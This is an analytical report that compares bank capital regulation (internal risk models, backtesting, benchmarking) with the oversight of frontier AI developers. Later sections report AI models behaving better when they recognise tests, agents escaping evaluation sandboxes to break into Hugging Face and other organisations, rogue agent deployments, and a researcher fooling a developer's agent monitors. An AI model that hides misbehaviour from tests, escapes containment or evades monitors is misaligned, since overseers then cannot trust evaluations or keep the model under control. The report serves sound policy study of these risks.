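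The Basel Committee gave up some accuracy to keep the formula workable. A loan to a property company adds more risk to a bank that has lent to nobody else than to one with borrowers in every industry, yet the formula assigns both loans the same capital. Allowing for the rest of the portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors, so the Committee calibrated the formula to a well-diversified bank and left concentrated ones to the supervisor's review. It chose a high confidence level, 99.9%, partly to protect against errors in the banks' own estimates. The Committee derived the correlations itself, using data on companies' defaults that supervisors from the big economies supplied.

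### What approval and supervision cost

The bank bears the first part of the cost. The current Basel Framework sets out, in 11 sections, the minimum requirements a bank must meet to start using the IRB approach and to keep using it. They cover the design and daily operation of the rating system, corporate governance, risk estimation, and validation, in which the bank tests whether its estimates are sound. Each requires staff, records and computer systems that a bank on the standardised approach can largely do without.

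The supervisor then needs people who can question all this. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, counted the staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises most of the largest financial firms in the United States. In 2014 it assigned each of these firms a dedicated team of 8 to 21 people, averaging 12, plus an average of 9 specialists in particular kinds of risk. Of the roughly 675 staff in its whole supervision group, 27 worked on model risk, the risk that a model is wrong or that a bank misuses it, across all the firms it supervised.

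Besides checking models, these people followed the firms' earnings, strategy and management, so far fewer than 21 people per firm would have looked at any one estimate. Eisenbach and colleagues describe a strategy in which the bank is responsible for identifying and managing its risks, while the Fed makes sure that it has strong processes for doing so and independently assesses its capital and ready cash. Even a large team therefore mostly tests how a bank arrives at its numbers, because it cannot recalculate them all. The Fed also moves its examiners between firms at least every five years, and the heads of the teams stayed for only 2.3 years on average. This rotation brings in fresh views, but each new examiner has to learn the firm from scratch.

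### Why banks are giving up market-risk models

For market risk, many banks have decided that their own models are no longer worth the effort. The revised framework of 2016, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), made the conditions for using them much stricter. Banks that meant to keep their models planned to use them for only 15–40% of their trading book, down from an average of 85%, according to ISDA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2024). ISDA, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, represents derivatives dealers and would like easier rules for models. Many other banks planned to move entirely to the standardised approach, although most banks with models had intended to keep them when the Basel Committee first consulted on the rules in 2012.

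Counts of the remaining banks are low but not directly comparable. Risk.net's *Study finds just 10 banks plan to apply for FRTB models* reported a finding by ISDA and the consultancy EY that at least 10 banks worldwide would apply. Another Risk.net article, *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction*, listed only four known applicants as the new rules were coming into force. After a delay to the European rules, Capco's *AIMA at a crossroads* named just BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and Intesa Sanpaolo as still working actively towards approval. The first count covers plans, the second known applications and the third a single region, so they do not establish a steady fall from ten to three, but all three indicate that modelling for market risk has become a specialty of very few banks.

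The reason is largely commercial. A Risk.net editorial from about 2022, *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB*, says that banks weigh an uncertain saving in capital against the certain cost of developing, validating and getting approval for a model. Suppose a model frees 200 million in capital, and capital costs the bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money. The model then saves 10 million a year, so a bank that spends 12 million a year building and defending it would do better with the regulator's table. The output floor reduces the saving further. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival* points out that a bank's credit-risk models may already use up all the relief the floor permits, in which case its market-risk models would save it nothing more.

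Some regulators now want banks to return to using internal models. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, published final rules in January 2026 and then proposed changes to encourage more banks to use models, according to Pithia and Lagan's *FRTB regulation*. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory*, in Risk.net, reports that risk managers expect little from a similar reform inspired by the American one.

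Strict tests can also select the wrong models. The Risk.net editorial reports that approval depends less on the quality of a model than on how the trading desk does business. A desk that hedges thoroughly holds positions whose gains and losses nearly cancel, so even a small modelling error is large relative to the net result. A desk that makes one-way bets has bigger net gains and losses, so the same error is proportionally smaller. The riskier desk can therefore win approval with a less accurate model.

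### The case against a single table

Defenders of internal models argue that standard rules make banks behave alike. If the regulator's table sets the risk weight for an asset too low, every bank has a reason to buy it. When its price falls, they all have a reason to sell, and the sales push the price down further. Risk specialists have made this argument in Risk.net, warning that a rush to the standardised approach increases herding and the danger to the whole system.

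Tables also go out of date. The standardised approach for trading books draws on price movements from the crash of 2008. ISDA has complained that it overstates the risk of carbon emission certificates, whose market has matured since then. The approach could equally come to understate the risk of other assets. Banks can update their own models sooner. By early 2022, 9 of 32 large European and North American banks had switched the stress period in their models from 2008 to the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Risk.net editorial.

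But banks' own models guard against herding only if the banks build them independently. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect a few vendors to dominate the supply of AI analytics to banks, because large suppliers have the advantage in computing power, skilled staff and data. Banks that buy the same analysis will react to a shock in the same way, which makes booms and busts worse. Fifty approved models from two suppliers may provide only two independent assessments of risk. The herding argument is therefore a good reason to keep some variety in how firms measure risk, but a much weaker reason to trust any one firm's measurement.

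The argument also applies to AI. If a law prescribed one test for dangerous capabilities, every developer would have reason to train its models to do well on it, and all of them would share any blind spot the test had.

### What it takes to check an AI developer

A tailored assessment of an AI model can make distinctions that a crude rule misses. Two models trained with the same computing power may differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a biological weapon, for instance because one developer removed the most dangerous material from the training data. A rule based on computing power alone would impose the same safeguards on both. Anthropic tries to draw a finer distinction by separating CB-1 from CB-2 models, which allowed it to release Opus 5.5 without treating it as a substitute for rare experts.

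Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that regulators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, and oversee closely how each developer meets them. More specific rules should follow as knowledge improves. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that developers' interests differ from the public's, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce than specific rules and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They therefore call for governments to build up capacity urgently, since their plan would place the heaviest demands on regulators in its first years, when regulators know least.

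Checking a developer's results takes computing power and access to the model, as well as staff. A bank examiner who doubts an estimate can ask for the loan files and easily reread them. To check a doubtful test result from an AI developer, a regulator has to run the model again, usually many times, because the same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The regulator also needs versions of the model that the public never sees, since a refusal from the commercial product is weak evidence of what the model could do without its filters.

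Experts are scarce even for simpler tasks. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper on banks' use of complex AI models from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that supervisors need training to evaluate these models and that existing techniques for explaining a model's output can be inaccurate or misleading. For calculating capital, it suggests that regulators might restrict such models to certain kinds of risk or apply output floors. This is how bank supervisors, with thirty years' practice in examining models, respond to models they cannot fully inspect. An AI regulator has to examine larger models of the same kind without that experience.

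The six METR employees at Anthropic are half as many as the New York Fed's average dedicated team, not counting its nine risk specialists. Even a larger team might struggle to keep up with releases. A bank can use an approved rating model for years, so one approval covers a long period of use. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and another generation followed in November. If a thorough check took three months, examiners would still be reporting on a model that the developer had already replaced. They could save time by approving the developer's method once and then checking only how it had applied the method to each new model, much as bank supervisors approve a rating system rather than each loan. But this works only while the method remains valid for more capable models, and models regularly become too capable for existing tests.

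### When the model reacts to the test

A bank may respond to risk measurement by choosing its methods or its loans with the formula in mind. Danielsson and Uthemann relate this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. An AI developer can respond in the same way. The AI model may also change its behaviour when examined, whereas a borrower's chance of default does not fall because an examiner has opened the file.

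Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and the researchers found experimental evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, while unawareness increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. o3 is now old, but the problem has persisted, as the suspicions in Mythos 5.2's output in November 2026 indicate.

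The same test result can reflect a negligible problem or a serious one, depending on the share of tests that a model recognised. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 0.4% of tests, and that it always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of them, all the misbehaviour comes from the other half, so the rate in situations it takes to be real is 0.8%. If it recognises 90%, the rate is 4%, and if it recognises 99%, the rate is 40%. Assuming perfect behaviour in recognised tests is extreme, since recognition probably changes behaviour only some of the time. Researchers can count how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning, but they cannot be sure how often it recognises one without mentioning it.

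The Basel Committee could set a high confidence level to protect against errors in banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) because it had a rough idea of how large those errors might be. A regulator could likewise add a margin to an AI developer's test results, but would not know whether to double them or multiply them by a hundred.

Even capability measurements, on which developers mostly want high scores, have become uncertain. METR expresses a model's capability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not consider its figures robust. Competing interests among evaluators cannot explain the differences, because METR produced all three figures. If a law had tied safeguards to the time horizon, the developer could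 have argued for the figure that required the least demanding safeguards, and the regulator would have had no settled method for contradicting it. Two banks may also disagree about a borrower's probability of default, but they agree on what counts as a default and can wait to see whether one occurs.

### When finer distinctions are worth the cost

A risk-sensitive rule is worth having if someone outside the firm can reliably tell apart the cases it treats differently, in time to affect the decision, and if treating them differently gains more than the checking costs. Large loan portfolios can meet this condition because a supervisor can compare many borrowers over many years, even though it can learn almost nothing from a single loan. For market risk, most banks have concluded that the gain is too small for them. They were judging their own profit, so the public might or might not benefit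 from better models.

Some AI assessments meet the condition better than others. Outside biologists with access to an unprotected model can probably tell whether it gives a novice useful help, and so whether it is above or below a threshold such as CB-1. But nobody outside Anthropic, and perhaps nobody inside it, can reliably tell a "very low" risk of catastrophic misalignment from a "low" one. A rule that required fewer safeguards for "very low" risk than for "low" risk would reward developers for a distinction that no examiner could check.

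When a developer concludes that its model is more dangerous than a simple rule would suggest and adds safeguards, a regulator can usually accept that conclusion without much checking, because the developer bears the burden of the extra safeguards. Examiners' time is better spent on findings that reduce what the developer has to do. If they cannot confirm such a finding, the regulator has good reason to apply the same cautious requirement to every model in the class, even though some harmless models will then have safeguards they do not need.

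## Testing risk estimates against what happened

Examiners who cannot confirm a risk estimate in advance can sometimes check it later against what happened, which is called backtesting. Bank regulators rely on backtesting most for trading models, because a trading desk produces new results every day. Loan outcomes take longer to appear, and none of the AI catastrophes that developers try to rule out has happened yet.

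### The Basel test for trading models

A breach is a day when a bank loses more than its value-at-risk (VaR). Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model at the 99% level has 2.5 breaches on average. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counted its breaches over the past 250 trading days every quarter, and the count put its model in a green, yellow or red zone. The capital requirement for market risk was roughly the bank's VaR times a multiplier, which started at 3 and rose with the number of breaches.

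| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if breaches are three times as frequent as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The Basel Committee calculated that an accurate model leaves the green zone by chance in about 11% of years, while a model with three times as many breaches as stated leaves it in about 87%. The test is less likely to catch smaller errors. A model with twice as many breaches as stated leaves the green zone in 56% of years. The Committee's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* repeats these calculations.

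The Basel Committee found no single cut-off that would pass accurate models and still flag inaccurate ones, so it created a yellow zone for the doubtful cases. A bank in this zone can avoid the higher multiplier by showing that its model is sound, since the Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". In the red zone, the multiplier increases automatically except in extraordinary circumstances.

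A longer record would distinguish good models from bad ones more reliably. With 500 days and the same rule for drawing the zones, the model with three times as many breaches as it should have would stay in the green zone only 3.5% of the time. But the bank might hold too little capital for two years before anyone acted, and its positions and the markets could change so much that results from the earlier days no longer showed how good the current model was.

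A fairly small error in VaR can triple the breach rate. If trading results follow a bell curve, a bank with a true VaR of 10 million will have three times as many breaches as expected when it reports a VaR of about 8.1 million. With a fixed multiplier of 3, it would need about 24 million in capital instead of 30 million. Under the 1996 scale, its multiplier would average about 3.6 once a full year of breaches had been counted, raising the requirement to about 29 million. The higher multiplier therefore recovers most of the capital the bank saved by understating VaR, but it adds little penalty and applies only after the breaches. A supervisor who finds a serious fault can also withdraw the model.

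The bank also has to decide which result to compare with its VaR. Its actual profit or loss includes fees and the day's new trades, which the model does not cover. Steady fee income can hide a model's errors, and a bad trade during the day can cause a breach even when the model is sound. The current rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, therefore require banks to also calculate what the previous evening's positions would have gained or lost if nobody had traded. Banks count the breaches under each measure and use the higher count. A day on which the bank cannot produce a figure counts as a breach, so missing data cannot improve its record.

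Supervisors consider why breaches happened as well as how many there were. A bank may have recorded a position wrongly, its model may be too coarse, or markets may have moved in a way that no model based on past prices would predict. The probabilities in the table assume that each day's result is independent of the others. But ten breaches within a few weeks of market upheaval may share one cause, which would make them weaker evidence against the model than ten independent breaches.

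### German loans before and after approval

Risk estimates for loans are harder to test, because each borrower provides only one outcome a year and a small portfolio of sound companies may have no defaults for several years. Researchers can test them better with records from many banks. For *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used a register of loans of at least 1.5 million euros kept by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

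Germany introduced the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study applied to use it. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, over several years. In the meantime, each bank had some loans under IRB and others still under the standardised approach. It reported a probability of default (PD) for both, but a low PD reduced its capital requirement only for the IRB loans. The PDs on the other loans therefore show how the same banks estimated risk when they had less to gain from a low figure.

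| Average, 2008–2012 | IRB loans | Same banks' loans still under the standardised approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reported PD | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual defaults within a year | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated the default rate on IRB loans by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 to 1.5 points in individual years. They slightly overestimated it on the other loans.

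Because the two groups might have contained different borrowers, Behn and colleagues examined companies that borrowed from at least two banks, one of which had moved its loan to the IRB approach while another had not. A PD describes the company rather than the terms of the loan, so the banks were estimating the same thing. For the same company in the same year, the PD was 22–29% lower on the IRB loan than on the other. For a company with the median PD, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

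Interest rates are a clue to what the banks believed. A bank that really thought a company was safer would normally charge it a lower rate, yet the rate on the IRB loan was one to two percentage points higher for the same company in the same year. This evidence is weaker than the rest. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, and they had only 1,677 observations for this comparison.

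The errors were also largest for loans with low PDs, where the Basel formula is steepest and a small cut in the PD saves a lot of capital. In the quarter of IRB loans with the lowest PDs, the banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Honest random errors would explain part of that gap, since any group selected for low estimates will include many that are too low by chance. By the same logic, the quarter with the highest PDs should have defaulted less often than predicted, but those loans defaulted 1.2 times as often as predicted. Banks with less capital also tended to give the same company a lower PD than better-capitalised banks did.

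In a rough calculation, Behn and colleagues replaced the reported probabilities of default with actual default rates. The banks would then have needed 34.7 billion euros more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

### Innocent explanations

The financial crisis does not seem to fully explain why the IRB estimates were too low, even though the data begin in 2008. They were too low in every year up to 2012, in the recovery as well as the slump. The same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and too high in the years that followed.

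Poor data should have produced the opposite pattern, because banks had to start with the portfolios for which they had the best models and enough past data, and supervisors held back the weaker ones. The IRB models were slightly better at predicting which companies would default. They ranked borrowers by risk roughly correctly, but their risk estimates were too low across the whole range.

The models could also have underestimated risk without anyone slanting them. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one wins its business, the PDs on new loans will be too low on average even if every bank is honest. Some of the findings fit this account. Banks did not noticeably lower the PDs of existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the IRB approach. The underestimate was 0.8 to 1 percentage point larger on IRB loans made the year after the reform than on those made the year before.

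Behn and colleagues cannot exclude this explanation, but a bank that won a customer through honest optimism should have charged less interest, not more. They suggest, without accusing the banks of fraud, that banks may have had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its management, once doing so raised the capital requirement. An examiner would find such an omission very hard to detect. Whatever the cause, the banks held less capital against these loans than the regulators had intended.

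Supervisors had approved the models behind all these estimates. They examined each model separately, so they had few defaults to work with in each review, and they could not see the interest rates on the loans. The European Central Bank began a review of approved models in 2017, ten years after Germany introduced the IRB approach. The review included more than 200 on-site examinations.

Researchers have found a similar pattern in trading, where backtesting is much easier. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that a bank's losses exceeded its own reported VaR substantially more often in the quarter after its equity capital fell. The effect was especially strong when the financial system was under stress. A market shock could produce this pattern even if banks reported their risk honestly, since it would reduce a bank's capital and cause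 larger losses than its model predicted. To separate the two explanations, they used a point in the Basel rules where the gain from understating risk changes sharply, and the results again suggested that banks were responding to the incentive to underreport. Behn and colleagues cite this study, and one by Plosser and Santos on banks' internal models, as confirming their own findings in other settings.

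### How long a clean record would have to be

Suppose an AI developer claims its models have less than one chance in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe in any year. If the true annual chance is p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual statistical standard rules out any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a cutoff of p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

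To support the developer's claim, 3/n must be no more than 1/1,000, which takes about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe. Ten developers would need 300 years. If ten developers have had clean records for five years each, their 50 developer-years rule out only an annual risk above about 6%. The true risk may be far lower, but the clean record alone is not enough to show that. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats every year as a repetition of the same trial. Developers now replace their models within months, and a weak model's good behaviour is poor evidence about a much stronger one.

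Bank regulators have a similar problem with the one-in-a-thousand bad year that the IRB formula is designed to cover. Observing a thousand banks for a year does not provide a thousand independent tests, because a severe recession hits all of them at once. Supervisors therefore test the probability of default (PD), which they can check against defaults in ordinary years, and rely on the regulator's formula to extrapolate from it to the very bad year.

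Outsiders could also check ordinary outcomes at AI developers, but no accepted formula connects those outcomes to the chance of a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues want developers to update their risk models with incidents and the results of simulated attacks, but they say researchers still have to develop a validated link between laboratory tests and real-world risk. Until such a link exists, outsiders can use outcomes to test individual steps in a developer's argument but not the developer's final estimate.

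### Near misses

A near miss is an event that goes part of the way towards a disaster. Several occurred in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

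These incidents are direct evidence against any claim that a developer can reliably contain its models during tests and notice when containment fails. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The incidents are much weaker evidence about how often an escape would end in catastrophe. METR judged that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Agents with a more destructive aim might do far more damage or might meet defences that these agents did not, and the incidents do not show which. The agents were also taking part in hacking exercises, so the same models may behave differently in ordinary use.

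A bank supervisor could not have called these incidents a failed backtest of Anthropic's earlier "very low" rating for misalignment risk, because the rating did not imply a particular number of incidents. If Anthropic had stated in advance how many containment failures it expected in a year, the supervisor could have tested that figure against the incidents. There was also no rule for how far the rating should move, whereas a bank with five breaches knew that its multiplier would normally rise by 0.40.

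A stated incident rate is useful only if incidents are frequent enough to count. If a developer expected 2.5 incidents a year and the true rate were three times as high, a regulator would detect the error about as often as in the VaR test. If the developer expected 0.1 a year and the true rate were 0.3, 74% of years would have no incidents. Counting failures per agent run gives a larger sample. By the rule of three, about 300,000 runs without a containment failure would support a claim that fewer than one run in 100,000 has one.

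Runs of the same model in the same test environment are not independent. A regulator would have to decide whether 700 agents joining one attack count as 700 failures or one, much as a bank supervisor has to decide how to count ten breaches in a single market upheaval. The regulator could also follow the Basel rule on missing figures by counting a run without complete logs as a failure. Otherwise a developer could improve its record by monitoring its agents less closely.

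### Forecasts of capability

A developer could publish dated forecasts of what its next models will be able to do and later compare them with the results. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 is still far from able to replace its research staff, and it could also publish the probability that a successor will be able to within a year. Comparing such forecasts with the results would show whether the developer foresees dangerous capabilities early enough to prepare safeguards, but not how many people would misuse a capability or how much harm would follow. The comparison also requires an agreed measure of the outcome, which is not always available. For example, METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol are incompatible.

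Suppose a developer gives each of ten unrelated dangerous developments a 10% chance of happening within a year, and a regulator investigates if three or more of them happen. The regulator would investigate 7% of the time if the estimates were accurate, and 62% of the time if each development really had a 30% chance. This test is weaker than the one for VaR but still informative. However, dangerous capabilities tend to improve together, so ten forecasts may amount to only a few independent ones.

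On the German loans, banks underestimated defaults only where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. A developer's good record at predicting mathematics scores would therefore be weak evidence that its forecasts about biological weapons are reliable, since a low estimate there may allow it to release a model with fewer safeguards. Regulators should score the forecasts that affect a developer's obligations separately from the rest, even though there will be fewer of them.

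### Safeguard failures found after release

A developer estimates how hard its safeguards will be to defeat before it releases a model, and many more people try to defeat them afterwards. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak when it released Opus 5.5. If outsiders later found one that had worked from the start, Anthropic's testing would have missed it. Over several releases, a regulator could compare the failures each developer expected with those that were found, and see which developers were consistently too optimistic.

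The number of known jailbreaks depends on how hard people look, and criminals who find one have no reason to report it. Two teams searching independently can provide a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. If one team finds 20 jailbreaks, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's. If it also found about half of all the jailbreaks, there are about 50 in total, of which the teams have found 35. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

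Such a record tests the developer's claims about its safeguards. A working jailbreak shows that someone could get past the filters, but not that anyone with the skill and intention to build a weapon has got past them, or that the model's answers would have made the difference. It also provides little evidence about misalignment, because the model is responding to a user's manipulation rather than acting of its own accord.

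## Comparing different developers' estimates of the same risk

Catastrophes are too rare for a regulator to test a developer's risk estimates against outcomes, but it can ask several assessors to estimate the same risk and compare their answers. Bank supervisors call this benchmarking, whereas AI researchers use "benchmark" to mean a standard test of a model's abilities. If four banks put a company's chance of default within a year at about 2% and a fifth puts it at 0.5%, the supervisor knows that at least one estimate is wrong without waiting to see whether the company defaults. A single gap may come from luck or better information, but a bank that consistently gives the lowest estimate across borrowers should explain why to the supervisor.

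### Banks that shared a loan

Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that each hold a share of one loan. Each bank therefore estimates the probability that the same borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than other members of the same syndicate.

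Plosser and Santos used data that American supervisors collect on large shared loans. An earlier version of their study, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan in each quarter, they took the median of the banks' reported probabilities of default (PDs) and measured each bank's distance from it. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Random errors would have roughly cancelled out over many loans.

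When a bank's Tier 1 ratio (its core capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point lower, its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point. For a typical loan in the study, lowering the PD from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the risk weight from about 90% to 75%, which reduces the required capital by a sixth. The 2014 paper puts the largest effect on risk-weighted assets at about a third, but Plosser and Santos's later slides give a safer figure of up to 20%.

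Incompetence is unlikely to explain the link between low capital and low risk estimates, because it should produce errors in both directions. Differences in temperament between banks wouldn't explain why individual banks' estimates also moved with their own capital over time. Plosser and Santos found some evidence that banks selected loans they honestly considered safer than other banks did, but the link remained after they allowed for this. It also held among banks that had arranged the loan themselves and so had less freedom to choose which loans to join.

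The pattern was strongest where a low estimate saved more capital or was harder to check, as with large loans and loans to private companies. The PDs that poorly capitalised banks reported also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged. This suggests that these banks used some information about their borrowers to set interest rates but left it out of the PDs they reported.

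None of this shows that the low estimates were wrong. The median is only the middle of what the banks reported, and the better-capitalised banks might have been too cautious. The German study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested the accuracy of banks' estimates by comparing them with actual defaults.

### When honest banks disagree

The loss given default (LGD) depends partly on the bank, so differences in it are harder to interpret than differences in the probability of default (PD). Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared both estimates for 659 syndicated loans held by nine large American banks in May 2011. Only three banks' PDs were consistently above or below the median bank's. Plosser and Santos found more consistent differences, but they had far more loans and followed them for over three years.

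Nearly all the banks' estimates of loss given default (LGD) differed consistently from the median bank's. The median LGD was 40.7%. For the same loan, the bank with the lowest estimates would have reported about 27.9% and the bank with the highest about 58.1%. Because the Basel formula makes the capital requirement proportional to LGD, the second bank would need roughly twice as much capital as the first for an identical portfolio.

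Firestone and Rezende think legitimate differences could explain at least part of this gap. A bank that is good at collecting bad debts loses less when a borrower defaults. The rules defined default more clearly than loss, so banks chose for themselves which small loans to include in their records and what interest rate to use in valuing late repayments. They also had little data, since only defaulted loans provide evidence about LGD. By contrast, banks could compare their PD estimates with figures from rating agencies, which may have made the PDs more accurate or only more alike.

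Two further findings bear on whether the banks were slanting their figures. A bank with low estimates of loss given default (LGD) was almost as likely to have high estimates of the probability of default as low ones, which would be unexpected if it were trying to lower every input to the formula. The banks also held larger shares of the loans to which they assigned lower LGDs, as they would if they believed their own estimates. But a bank also gains most from a low LGD on the loans where it has most at stake, and the study could not separate the two explanations. The nine banks were still preparing to use these estimates for their capital requirements, so low figures did not yet reduce the capital they had to hold.

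A supervisor therefore learns more from the bank's explanation than from its distance from the median. If the bank with the lowest LGDs says it recovers more from failed borrowers, its recovery records should show this.

### Portfolios for comparison

Most loans have only one lender, so regulators also give many banks the same portfolio to assess. In a trading-book study, the Basel Committee (2013) had 15 international banks calculate the risk of a hypothetical set of positions. For lending, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) combined supervisors' data on more than 100 banks with a comparison of 32 banks' estimates for governments, other banks and companies. Average risk weights varied considerably between banks. Some of that variation is intended, because banks hold different assets, but differences in holdings cannot explain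 different estimates for a common portfolio. In the European Union, banks with approved models regularly submit their results for set portfolios. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, analyses the results, and national supervisors must investigate banks whose results differ greatly from the rest.

### Two AI developers test each other

Three kinds of comparison could serve the same purpose for AI. In cross-testing, several developers examine one model, so any disagreement comes from the examiners. In common testing, one outside body examines every developer's model, so differences in the results reflect differences between the models. In a common-scenario exercise, several developers read the same written description of a model and its safeguards and estimate the risk, much as the banks did with the hypothetical portfolio.

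Anthropic and OpenAI tried something close to cross-testing in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models and relaxed some of the filters around its own models to make this possible. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

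Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, although o4-mini did worse on some measures. OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, often gave detailed help with harmful tasks, such as making improvised bombs, when the test setting encouraged it. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 best followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people it is meant to serve, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

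The models tested are now old, but the exercise showed that rival developers can examine each other's models and publish unflattering results about their own. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, and both placed o3 among the best models. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, so the finding is more credible than if it had come from OpenAI alone.

The figures are much harder to compare. OpenAI developed some of its test conversations by looking for weaknesses in its own models, then replayed them to Claude, so Claude may have done well partly because the attacks were designed for other models. In Anthropic's main test, one Claude model conducted the conversations and another scored them, normally without information identifying the model being tested. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting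 prompts. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 only after the researchers allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

Each company studied what its rival's models would try to do in difficult simulated situations, but did not estimate how likely they were to cause harm. For a comparison closer to the one between banks in a syndicate, two developers would have to examine the same model and independently judge whether it crossed an agreed threshold. The result would matter most before release, but that is also when a developer is least willing to show a model to a competitor, and when the competitor has most to gain from exaggerating the model's faults.

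### One examiner for every developer

An outside body can test unreleased models without giving rivals access to them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs different developers' models through the same cyber range, a simulated computer network that the models try to break into. If a developer reports that its model is weak at cyberattacks but the model gets further through the range than rival models do, the developer should explain the discrepancy.

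METR carried out the broadest exercise of this kind in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR examined "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

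METR assessed the companies over the same period, whereas the companies' own reports appear at different times and answer different questions. METR considers periodically assessing a whole company a much more promising approach to misalignment risk than assessing a single model at its public release. Periodic assessments would also make benchmarking easier, because the developers' answers would cover the same months and include models that they use only internally.

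Even so, METR did not examine every company equally closely. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and with modest effort disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. Monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. This was valuable evidence about Anthropic, but a regulator could not use it to rank Anthropic's monitoring below a competitor's unless someone attacked the competitor's monitoring as hard. Without equally demanding tests, the company that gives examiners the most access may look the worst.

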